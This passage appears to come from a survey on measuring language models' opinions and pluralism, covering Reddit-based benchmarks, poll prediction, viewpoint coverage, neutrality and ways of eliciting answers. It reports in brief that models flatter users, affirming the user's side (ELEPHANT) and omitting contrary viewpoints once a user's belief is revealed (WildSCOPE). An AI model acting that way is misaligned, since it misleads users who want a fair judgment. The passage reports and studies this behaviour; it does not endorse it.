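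Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese. When the forum had blamed a post's writer, DeepSeek and Qwen gave the YTA verdict over 20% less often in Chinese than in English, while Claude's verdicts stayed stable. The researchers note that using DeepSeek as both translator and judge could have distorted the result. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude was given the same Chinese text.

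Translating a prompt can change both the language of the story and the language in which the model reasons about it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varies the two separately, again using 847 dilemmas from the forum. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story language shifted them by 3.5. The study also includes 1,048 dilemmas that originated in Chinese, with their own human judgments. These help because the Reddit verdicts come from readers of an English-language forum, so they can show that a model's judgment changed in Chinese but not whether it moved closer to what Chinese readers think.

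### Polls with thousands of voters

Some subreddits let members attach a poll to a post, which gives researchers vote counts without any need to interpret comments. Mao, Tao and Wang (2025), in *MindVote*, gathered 3,891 polls from Reddit and 3,757 from Weibo, a Chinese social network, for a total of 7,648. They reduced these in four stages:

1. They removed advertising and polls with corrupted data.
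2. They removed near-duplicates and ran an automatic toxicity check, keeping only polls that scored below 0.4.
3. They removed polls with 100 votes or fewer and confirmed that the rest existed on the platforms.
4. They kept only polls whose options have a natural order, such as "not at all threatened" to "very threatened". DeepSeek-R1 made this decision, and human annotators checked it with moderate agreement.

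The researchers translated each of the remaining 1,959 polls from English to Chinese or the reverse, bringing the published total to 3,918. A score averaged over all 3,918 measures performance in two languages, but it still relies on human votes from only 1,959 polls.

The topics are quite unlike Pew's. Politics accounts for 7% of the polls, personal finance 8%, video games 6% and cooking 5%. In a typical poll, 6,567 Reddit users said in April 2025 how threatened they felt by AI replacing their job. Mao and colleagues say the toxicity check was meant to remove "overly controversial subjects" as well as hate speech, so the set probably has too few of the most divisive questions. The requirement for ordered options also excludes a poll on which of several films is best, although people disagree about films at least as readily as about their feelings towards AI.

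The prompt tells the model to act as an expert in predicting opinion. It contains the question and options, facts about the platform (for example, 58% of Reddit's users are American and 46% have a college education) and some background on the topic. The model must estimate the percentage of votes for each option. A good score therefore means that the model can predict these voters' opinions, but it may give quite different answers when asked for its own.

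Mao and colleagues report the results next to a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score for giving every option an equal share. They estimate the ceiling by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the real votes and comparing them with the full result, since even a perfect method can't predict chance variation among voters. The first column below uses the same kind of score as OpinionQA, which gives partial credit for votes placed on a neighbouring option. The second column shows the share of polls in which the model correctly named the most popular option.

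| Model | Match with the vote | Most popular option correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.972 | 96.4% |
| o3-medium | 0.892 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.891 | 56.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.891 | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.880 | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.876 | 55.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.807 | 36.9% |
| Floor | 0.701 | 30.7% |

The best model scored a match of 0.892, compared with 0.701 for ignoring the question altogether. It covered about 70% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling on the first measure and about 42% on the second. It usually placed opinion in roughly the right part of the scale, but it picked the wrong winner in about two polls out of five. Models did better on social issues and lifestyle than on technology and entertainment, where slang and in-jokes change quickly. Models that other researchers had tuned on survey answers did worse than the ordinary versions.

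Western models were strongest on Reddit and Chinese ones on Weibo. Translation made little difference, so Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to culture rather than language. On the World Values Survey, however, DeepSeek-R1 had matched American opinion more closely than Chinese opinion. The findings are compatible because the first compares several models on the same platform and the second compares one model's scores for two countries. Predicting a Weibo poll on a television series also requires local knowledge that answering a questionnaire on religion and family does not.

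### Threads split into separate opinions

People in a discussion thread can raise any consideration they like, while a poll limits them to preset options. This makes their responses richer but much harder to compare with a model's answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildSCOPE, a dataset of threads, and PluralEval, a method for scoring models' answers against it.

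The dataset has about 1,200 threads from r/AmITheAsshole, r/AskPolitics and r/AskEconomics. PluralEval first breaks each comment into separate opinions. A reply to the dinner post might read "You warned him, so NTA, but paying by card just this once wouldn't have killed you", which contains one opinion about fair warning and another about generosity. The method then groups opinions that make the same point across the thread and summarizes each group. These summaries are the viewpoints a model ought to mention. Another model checks which of them an answer contains, and the proportion it finds is the answer's *coverage*. If the dinner thread has eight viewpoints and an answer mentions five, its coverage is 62.5%.

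In their public exchange with reviewers, Mundada and colleagues explain that they ask a model for several opinions at once, such as ten possible views of a situation. This imitates a user who asks what other people might think. The score therefore measures the range of views a model can list on request, which may be wider than the range it offers to a person who just asks whether they were wrong.

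The main finding is that coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief, and the missing opinions were mainly those contrary to the user's. Revealing the belief also affected how well models judged which of two viewpoints was more popular, measured by the total votes for the comments expressing each one. On pairs from r/AmITheAsshole that differed by at least ten votes, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt included a belief.

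This second result is more reliable because the votes provide the correct answer, whereas coverage depends on the model that does the checking. Two people reviewed 100 of that model's decisions and agreed with 80% of them. In most of the errors, the model had counted a related opinion as a match. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects every model being tested, so comparisons still hold. That is plausible when the same model answers with and without the user's belief. It is less certain when comparing models with different styles, since a vague answer is related to more opinions and so has more chances to be wrongly matched. A reviewer also asked for evidence that people regard high-scoring answers as more balanced. The researchers replied that judges would first need to know every viewpoint in the crowd. That is a real difficulty, but the question remains open.

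A list of viewpoints taken from a thread also includes only what its participants chose to write. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that coverage is relative to the viewpoints a collection method reveals. For example, the commenters on the dinner thread might not mention that in some families the eldest sibling always pays. A model that mentioned this would gain no coverage, even though some readers could find it the most useful part of the answer.

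In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by taking their viewpoints from Kialo, a debating site where users post brief arguments for and against a claim. They chose 762 arguments on 100 topics and found similar Reddit comments. GPT-4o then expanded each argument into five paragraphs in the style of the comments. Human raters checked 100 expansions and gave them an average of 4.92 out of 5 for fidelity to the original argument. The Reddit comments averaged only 3.31 for relevance, so the expansions seem to have stayed on topic partly because GPT-4o did not use the poorly matched comments.

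In the tests built from this material, a model has to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph, match an expanded argument to its original and work out which side a mixed passage favours. Models tended to count too many opinions and to misread sentences in which the writer concedes a point before rejecting it. The tasks have correct answers because the researchers know which arguments went into each paragraph. They test whether a model can tell opinions apart, which it must do before its coverage of a debate means much.

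### What Reddit data cannot show

Researchers can't weight Reddit votes the way Pew weights its panel's answers, because the voters are anonymous, they choose which posts to read, and there is no list of the people who saw a post but didn't vote. A reviewer of WildSCOPE pointed out that Reddit's users are heavily male and ideologically skewed, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to acknowledge this and to treat their results as specific to the platform. Site-wide figures are only a rough guide to the users of any one subreddit, because r/AskEconomics and r/AmITheAsshole probably have different readers.

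Collecting more votes doesn't correct for who chooses to vote. The poll about AI and jobs drew 6,567 votes, so its sampling error is tiny, but if people who worry about AI were twice as likely to respond, another 6,000 votes would have the same bias. Anonymity also rules out most of the comparisons that OpinionQA allows. A researcher can test whether a model's answers resemble the forum's, but not whether they resemble those of its older or religious members.

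Votes on comments are also not independent of one another, because readers can see which comments are doing well. An early comment has more time to collect votes than a late one, and people may upvote a comment because it is funny or well written. A viewpoint's vote total therefore reflects how many people hold it, how early someone expressed it and how well they put it. The same applies to a forum verdict that rests on one top comment.

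Each post tells only one side of the story. In the dinner post, the brother might say that "fine, whatever" ended a long argument and that he had offered to pay. The forum's high rate of NTA verdicts may partly reflect how people describe their own quarrels, so agreement with the forum shows that a model judges the story as readers did, not that it judges the quarrel fairly. The problem is more serious for models than for the forum because *ELEPHANT*, a test of flattery in chatbots, found that models tend to affirm whichever side the user presents.

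Deletions can also skew the sample. Volunteer moderators and Reddit's administrators delete some posts, and posters delete others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reasonably excluded both kinds, since a post without its text can't serve as a prompt. But people have more reason to delete a post if hundreds of strangers called them an asshole than if the strangers cleared them. If many people delete posts for that reason, the remaining posts overstate how often the forum sides with the poster. Researchers' minimum scores and vote counts also skew the sample, because they favour stories that entertained a crowd over the duller disagreements that people may bring to a chatbot.

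Finally, the post may be in a model's training data. Reddit is a common source of training text, and a popular post can appear there with its verdict and hundreds of comments, so a model that gives the forum's verdict might be reproducing it from memory. To avoid this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts written after their models' training data ended, as far as the companies had disclosed the dates. This precaution becomes less effective over time, because posts from early 2023 can be in the training data of any model released since. Li and colleagues used the forum's top-rated posts going back to 2018 and do not discuss the overlap. If their models had memorised some verdicts, the true disagreement with the forum would be larger than they measured. MindVote's polls, from 2019 to 2025, carry the same risk for newer models.

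Researchers can collect fresh posts for each new model, but then they can't compare the results with earlier ones. They can also rewrite old posts, though the new wording may change a model's verdict for reasons unrelated to memory.

### Posters' privacy and Reddit's terms

The people who write these posts wanted advice from strangers, and few can have expected AI companies to test models on their posts. The relatives and partners they describe had no choice about being included. Pseudonyms offer limited protection, because anyone who was involved may recognise a story about a particular wedding or inheritance, and searching for a quoted sentence can lead to the poster's account and everything else they have written. Sachdeva and van Nuenen reprint the post about the sister and the morning-after pill in their paper. A paraphrase with altered details would have illustrated the models' disagreement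 nearly as well.

Mao and colleagues report removing personal information from the Weibo polls, but the conference submission form for WildSCOPE lists "N/A" for whether the data contain personally identifying or offensive material. That answer is hard to accept for a dataset that includes quarrels from r/AmITheAsshole.

Dropping posts that were deleted before collection respects the wishes of the people who deleted them, but not of people who delete their posts later, whose text stays in the dataset and in any model that a company trains on it. Researchers could instead publish only the posts' identification numbers and let each user download what is still online. The dataset would then shrink as people deleted their posts, so two teams working a year apart would test slightly different sets. Downloading has also become harder because Reddit restricted access to its data interface in April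 2023, shortly after Sachdeva and van Nuenen finished collecting.

Reddit's user agreement also limits what others may do with the site, and the company is now enforcing those limits in court. It sued Anthropic in California, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts without permission to train Claude. The five claims include breach of contract, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, but not copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was essentially a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to the state court in San Francisco in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*).

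The difference matters because AI companies have defended themselves in copyright cases by arguing that training is fair use, and fair use is not a defense to a breach of contract claim. The judge's order says that Anthropic is bound by Reddit's user agreement. Rijo explains that this statement rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic has not yet had to answer, and that the order decides where the case will be heard, not who should win. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the claims also concern "interference with privacy covenants owed to users". Reddit is therefore relying partly on its promises to the posters, who did not bring the case.

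In a second lawsuit, Reddit accuses SerpApi, a company that sells automated access to search results, of scraping Reddit content to sell to the AI search company Perplexity. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan has let most of the case proceed but has not decided it. Both suits concern commercial training. Neither ruling settles whether a university team may collect a few thousand posts to test a model, but a team that scrapes the site would face the same user agreement, whatever it intends to do with the posts.

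## Choosing a standard when no answer is correct

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) places questions on a spectrum, with "what is the capital of France?" towards one end and "is abortion wrong?" towards the other. For questions like the one about abortion, the same answer can do well by one standard and badly by another.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. By these definitions, "abortion is wrong" and "abortion is not wrong" are both reasonable and neither is correct.

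### Why accuracy has no meaning here

A researcher who reports accuracy on subjective prompts needs an answer key, usually based on majority opinion. In an invented example, 60% of a country's adults think abortion is acceptable and 40% think it is wrong. If the majority view is the key, a model that always answers "acceptable" scores 100%, while a model whose answers split 60 to 40, matching the public's, scores 60%. If the researcher instead compares each answer with that of a randomly chosen adult, the model that never gives the minority view still scores higher, with 60% against 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) for the model that matches the public.

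"The model agreed with the top comment on 74% of posts" is a better way to report the result than "The model was 74% accurate on moral dilemmas", which implies that the dilemmas had right answers.

Researchers nevertheless usually compare models' answers with a human answer key. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard in 52 of the papers, and checked whether a verdict was reasonable in only ten. Snoswell and colleagues' main objection is that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments can contradict each other even if every person is consistent.

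For example, suppose three readers of the post about the brother's birthday dinner agree that the poster is blameless only if two conditions hold: the warning was clear, and a clear warning is enough to excuse leaving early.

| Reader | Was the warning clear? | Is a clear warning enough? | Is the poster blameless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
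| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that matched the majority on all three questions would be 100% "accurate" and would contradict itself.

Asking experts instead of the public doesn't remove the problem, since experts disagree too. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as something to understand rather than as noise. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for moralizing language, reports a model's departures from the human labels as variance, not errors.

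### Matching a population, a group or a forum

The best argument for using a national population as the standard is that neither the developer nor the tester chooses its opinions. If a model's answers on abortion are far from those of American adults, the developer can't blame the gap on the tester's politics. This standard also suits researchers who want a model to stand in for survey respondents. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as the population does.

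But someone still has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that a general chatbot like ChatGPT has no obvious one. A perfect match would also include the population's prejudices. If 15% of adults say they would object to neighbours of another race, the model would have to voice that objection in 15% of its answers to that question. The tester could exclude such answers as unreasonable, but would then no longer be comparing the model with the public's full range of opinions. Matching a distribution also creates a problem for individual users, who usually see only one answer. A model that matched the invented public above would tell a random six in ten users that abortion is acceptable and the rest that it is wrong.

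Using a particular group as the standard makes sense when a product serves that group or when users want help expressing its views. But when one model has to serve groups that disagree, no single opinion distribution can match them all. Suppose that 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans think abortion is acceptable. A model that says so in 60% of its answers is 25 points from each party, and every point it moves towards one party takes it a point further from the other. Whatever percentage the model gives, its distances from the two parties add up to at least 50 points.

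A model can represent two groups with different outlooks only by changing its answers when told which group to represent, which Sorensen and colleagues call *steerable pluralism*. They argue that if a model is tuned so heavily towards one outlook that nobody can steer it, it is of little use to people with other outlooks. The tester still has to decide which outlooks to allow.

One advantage of using a forum's verdict as the standard is that the forum's readers judged the same detailed story that the model receives. But r/AmITheAsshole has no verdict on abortion in general. At most, its users judge someone's conduct, as in the post about the sister and the morning-after pill, and people who disagree about abortion might well agree about how a brother or sister should behave. The verdict also leaves out the reasons behind it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore reports both how often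 a model's label matches the human majority's and how far the moral grounds the model gives differ from those that people give. The paper stresses that the second figure "is not a moral error score".

### Covering the range of reasonable views

A tester can measure how many of the reasonable answers a model covers, instead of choosing whose answer it should give. Sorensen and colleagues call the set of reasonable answers the *Overton window*, a term from political science for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A reply that includes every reasonable answer is *Overton-pluralistic*. On abortion, such a reply would explain the main positions and the reasons for each. This standard is attractive because it lets users weigh the arguments themselves.

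Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test on this idea with 60 questions, eight models and 1,208 Americans. Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's reply represented their perspective.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

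The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. They counted a reply as covering a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 on average. So the people who hold a view decide whether a reply represents it, whereas Mundada and colleagues have another model decide. Each of the eight models covered between 35% and 42% of the viewpoints on average. Even when the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight replies covered it, the figure rose only to 69%.

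Coverage does not depend on how common a view is. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of the 13 viewpoints, a coverage of 0.15, but 82% of participants held one of those two. Its coverage was higher on whether Russia is an ally, at 0.50 (four of eight viewpoints), although only 7% of participants held one of those four. Coverage also counts viewpoints that almost nobody holds. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with a 1.7% share, such as one on diversity programmes, represents one person. Counting such a viewpoint is hard to reconcile with Sorensen and colleagues' requirement that a reasonable answer have either some evidence or substantial support.

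Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a weighted score, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. A reply that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, which is higher than seven of the eight models managed. The weighted scores also depend heavily on the topic:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 questions on values and everyday life |
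|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.540 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.269 | 0.617 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.177 | 0.530 |

The model o4-mini did best on political questions but worst of all eight models on everyday questions, such as whether a family should always stick together. A tester interested in family quarrels therefore can't rely on a ranking from political questions.

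The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would rate newer models, so that they could include these models without another survey. On the political questions, this gave unweighted scores of 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. The order of the newer models is uncertain, because the same method overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.103, and the best and worst of the eight models that people had rated were only 0.139 apart.

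Whether tuning makes a model less pluralistic can depend on which standard the researcher uses. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA with those of Americans, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The distance was 0.36 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the tuned version, so by this standard tuning appears to make the model less pluralistic. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examines open-ended answers and finds that diversity appears to fall mainly because tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and combine in one long reply what the base model spreads over several. If the standard is how much a single reply covers, this can be an improvement.

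A model can also cover a wide range of views and still misrepresent how common each one is. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews written by models with reviews from Goodreads. Some models came close to covering the whole range of human perspectives, but the rarer perspectives were underrepresented in their reviews.

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes its viewpoints from documents instead of participants. The researchers collected 2,941 debatable questions and found three to five web pages on each, from domains such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the points of view from these pages and expanded each into a "partial answer". Human annotators checked the partial answers, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two annotators had found inadequate. The remaining ones are not always distinct. For a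 question about birth order and personality, one says that birth order has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" traits, and another says that it has no effect on four of those traits.

To score a reply, Xu and colleagues give it to a small language model and measure how well that model can then predict each partial answer. A partial answer is easier to predict if the reply already makes the same point, so a lower score means a wider range of perspectives. A separate yes-or-no check records whether the reply acknowledges that people disagree. GPT-4o did best of the 12 models on both measures, scoring 3.07 for range and acknowledging the dispute in 95% of its replies. The smallest model, Qwen2 0.5B, had the worst range score, 6.56, but still acknowledged the dispute in 79% of its replies, so mentioning a controversy is evidently much easier than explaining it.

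The scores for range may partly reflect the length of the replies. The five models with the best scores also wrote the longest replies, averaging 381 to 434 tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 199 tokens and came eighth. A longer reply has room for more perspectives, but it also gives the scoring model more text for predicting the partial answers. The prompt also affects the scores. GPT-4o mini's score improved from 3.91 to 2.13 when the researchers asked for a comprehensive answer, so its ordinary replies had left out perspectives that it could supply.

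### Neutrality and false balance

A chatbot may influence its users, which is a good reason to want one that doesn't take sides on abortion. But it is hard to say what that would involve. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that complete neutrality is unattainable because even taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. For example, where abortion is illegal, a chatbot that won't discuss it does nothing to challenge the law.

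The same work proposes ways to approximate neutrality instead. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) lists eight of them, including refusing to answer, avoiding the issue, presenting several reasonable views, being open about any bias, and offering people a choice of models. A model that refuses to discuss abortion and one that explains five positions on it could both count as neutral, so a neutrality score means little unless the tester says which approximation it measures.

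A tester who scores stances on a scale also has to decide where the middle is. Allowing abortion until partway through pregnancy is near the middle of a scale that runs from a total ban to no restrictions, but it falls outside a scale that runs from a total ban to a ban with an exception for rape. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality by balanced approval instead of by a midpoint between positions. This avoids placing each position on a line, but the result depends on whose approval the tester tries to balance.

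Neutrality and coverage can also conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with another study's ratings of political slant on the seven models and 15 questions the studies shared. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a general pattern, but o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked as the second most slanted model in the other study, so a tester shouldn't substitute one measure for the other.

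Giving both sides equal space is particularly misleading when a question is partly factual. DebateQA asks how crop circles form, and its points of view include both natural phenomena and extraterrestrial beings. A reply that omits the extraterrestrial explanation is likely to get a worse score, though it may serve the user better. Questions about abortion also mix facts with values, since reasonable people differ on whether it is wrong, but how often it causes complications is a matter for medical evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, but they note that current models struggled to do this.

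Xu and colleagues warn that their own measures carry risks. Users could take a wide range of views on climate change as a sign that all are equally valid, and a developer could exploit the check for whether a model acknowledges disputes to build one that presents settled facts as open questions. They also removed partial answers that violated basic ethics, and say they would exclude any that defended segregation on grounds of racial superiority. Excluding such answers is sensible, but it means that the researchers, as well as the sources, determine which views a model must cover.

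### Consistency with the model's own answers

A tester can avoid human reference data altogether by comparing a model's answers with one another. Researchers at IBM did this with the Preference, Opinion, and Belief survey (POBs), which they present in *Think Again!*. It covers 20 topics, with 12 to 38 questions on each. Llama 3.3 70B drafted the questions, and the researchers edited them. On topics with two opposing sides, such as pro-choice and pro-life, each answer has a value *p* from −1 for one side to 1 for the other, with 0 for neutral. There are three measures:

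- **Reliability** shows how similar a model's answers are when the researchers ask the same question five times. A score of 1 means that they are identical.
- **The non-neutrality index** is the average of |*p*|, with refusals counted as 0. It measures how strong the answers are, whichever side they favour.
- **The topical consistency index** is 1 minus the standard deviation of *p* across the questions on a topic.

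Suppose three models answer four questions about abortion. The first gives the strongest pro-choice answer every time, so it scores 1 for both non-neutrality and consistency. The second always answers "neutral", so it scores 0 for non-neutrality and 1 for consistency. The third gives the strongest pro-choice answer twice and the strongest pro-life answer twice, so it scores 1 for non-neutrality and 0 for consistency. People on both sides can accept consistency as a measure, since neither side wants advice that changes from one question to the next. But a model with repellent views can be perfectly consistent. The IBM researchers also acknowledge that inconsistency may reflect a nuanced position. Someone who supports abortion early in pregnancy and opposes it later could give answers at both ends of the scale.

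The researchers found that models with stronger opinions were much less consistent, with a correlation of about −0.9 between the two indices. They see an inherent tension between strong opinions and consistency, but part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. A nearly neutral model necessarily scores well on consistency because its answers are all close to 0 and so can't be far from one another.

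They also tested whether extra reasoning would make ten models more neutral. Each model answered directly, then after writing out its reasoning, and then after reviewing that reasoning. Half of the models ended up with stronger opinions than in their direct answers and half with weaker ones, as the non-neutrality scores of four models illustrate:

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | After review |
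|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Models with mild opinions tended to become more opinionated, and those with strong opinions less opinionated. After review, nine of the ten models had higher topical consistency than when they answered directly, though usually by only a few hundredths, and nine had lower reliability. The researchers reasonably conclude that extra reasoning offers only limited gains. However, they produced the extra reasoning by changing the prompts of models that are now old, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

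POBs also relies on human judgment more than the phrase "reference-free" suggests. The researchers chose the ends of each scale, and the scale determines which answers count as strong. On the topic "LGBTQ+ Inclusion vs. Restriction", for example, a neutral score means a position halfway between the two, which many people would not call neutral.

### Judging the reasons instead of the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues propose that models, like people in a diverse society, should be expected to be reasonable rather than to hold particular views. By their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. A model could meet this standard with either view of abortion, but it would fail if it appealed to a woman's right to decide in one case and ignored that right in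 a similar one without explaining the difference. In the birthday dinner case, a model could give the same label as the forum and still do badly if it overlooked the warning.

Researchers rarely test models in this way. In the survey, 27 of the 69 papers assess the quality of a model's reasoning, but none checks whether the stated reasons led to the verdict. Almost all of them present cases in which the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. Only three test whether a model can tell that it needs more information. In the dinner story, for example, a good adviser might first ask what the brother meant by "fine, whatever".

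There is some evidence that people who disagree about a verdict can agree about its parts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examines 21 cases in which people disagreed about which of two replies was better. The seven raters agreed on the better reply 57.6% of the time and on specific attributes 92.8% of the time. Agreement varied widely between attributes, though. When models acting as judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy. Breaking a verdict into parts can therefore show where people disagree without resolving the disagreement. Raters' own views can also affect which reasons they accept. For example, someone who believes that abortion is killing may find every argument from personal choice inadequate.

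### Matching the standard to the question

Asking users which standard they prefer is unlikely to settle the matter, because they disagree about whether a model should share their values. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with broad agreement. Alignment with the person's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

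The choice of standard has to depend on what the tester wants to find out. A workable rule is to first check any factual part of the question against evidence, then write down the claim the score is meant to support and use the standard named in that claim.

| What the tester wants to know | Standard to use | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer as the country's adults do? | National population | The country and the survey year |
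| Can it represent Catholic opinion on abortion? | Catholics' opinion distribution | The instruction that named the group |
| Does it judge quarrels as a forum's readers do? | Forum verdict, or preferably the share of each label | "Agreement with the forum", not "accuracy" |
| Does it show users the range of the debate? | Coverage | Who decided which views were reasonable, and how many people hold each |
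| Does it avoid favouring a side? | Neutrality | The ends of the scale and how refusals count |
| Does it treat similar cases alike? | The model's other answers | Which cases the tester considers similar |
| Is its moral advice well reasoned? | The quality of its reasons | Who judged the reasons, and by what criteria |

Some claims need more than one standard. A company that says its chatbot gives "balanced and reliable" answers about abortion would have to check the medical facts, measure how well the answers cover different views, and test whether the answers stay consistent. A close match with national opinion would not show that the answers are accurate, balanced or consistent, because a model can reproduce the public's split across many answers while giving each user a single view with no explanation.

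## Getting the model to answer

The way a tester asks a question can change the result as much as the choice of model does. The table shows five common ways to ask a model Pew's question about guns.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the option letters | How the next-token probability divides among the options, from a single run | What the model writes when it doesn't begin with a letter |
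| Force a choice many times | How often the model picks each option | Neutral and conditional answers |
| Ask for percentages | The model's estimate of how people answer | Which option the model would pick itself |
| Ask for free text and classify it | The position a user would read, including "it depends" | Whatever the classifier misreads |
| Ask for the answer of, say, a Republican | What the model has learned about Republicans | The model's default answer, and much of the disagreement among Republicans |

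### Option letters and written answers

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both relied on the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, which assumes that the model is about to write a letter. A tuned model may instead begin with "Sure" or "As an AI", in which case the letters have very little probability. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one then hides how small they were.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested the assumption that a model's most probable letter matches the answer it goes on to write. They gave six models 414 questions from OpinionQA, asking each question ten times with the options reshuffled. The letter and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but a good deal remained after they were excluded. Telling the models to start with a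 single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it.

Showing the required format through an example often made the problem worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Written answers also changed less than first letters when the options were reordered, again in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage for written answers, except where they already agree with the first letters.

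*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. One small model started by answering the quoted question, putting nearly all its probability on the letter A and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. Rescaling the five numbers' probabilities to sum to one still produces a forecast. Averaged over three models of the same family, such forecasts were no better than chance.

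To fix this, they start by adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling, and they treat a total below one half as a warning. The invented gun example would pass, because the letters' probabilities added up to 0.80. Supplying the first words of the reply ("Out of 100 such readers, about") raised the typical total above one half in all nine models they tested.

Even when a model's answer does begin with a letter, the letter probabilities may not reflect everything the model has learned. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models exactly how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The models' probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, but the models came close when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or gave a percentage. The researchers then had models reproduce the opinions of groups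 such as Democrats or women on poll questions and books. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, GPT-4 scored 0.550 with letter probabilities, 0.278 with a sequence of 30 answers and 0.229 with percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than GPT-4's letter probabilities.

The largest comparison of methods supports the same conclusion, with one exception. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used eight methods and ten open-weight models to produce 32 million predictions of how particular Americans and Germans had answered. They advise against letter probabilities, partly because these change so much with the format. When the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models' answers under this method agreed with one another at only 0.27, where 1 is perfect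 agreement. Agreement was 0.74 for forced choices and 0.76 for classified free text. For groups of voters in the 2016 American election, however, no method did significantly better than first-token probabilities. The large gains were for German elections, which had nine or ten options.

Both studies measure how well a model predicts people, so neither shows that percentages are the best way to get a model's own default answer.

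Asking a model for a group's answer brings a further distortion, because the model's answers follow the persona's traits more closely than real people's answers follow their own. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the traits in a persona explain 71% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about income redistribution, but only 9% of the variation in real people's. Some of that gap could come from people answering carelessly, but even if half the variation in their answers were noise, traits would explain only 18% of the rest.

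### The Political Compass study

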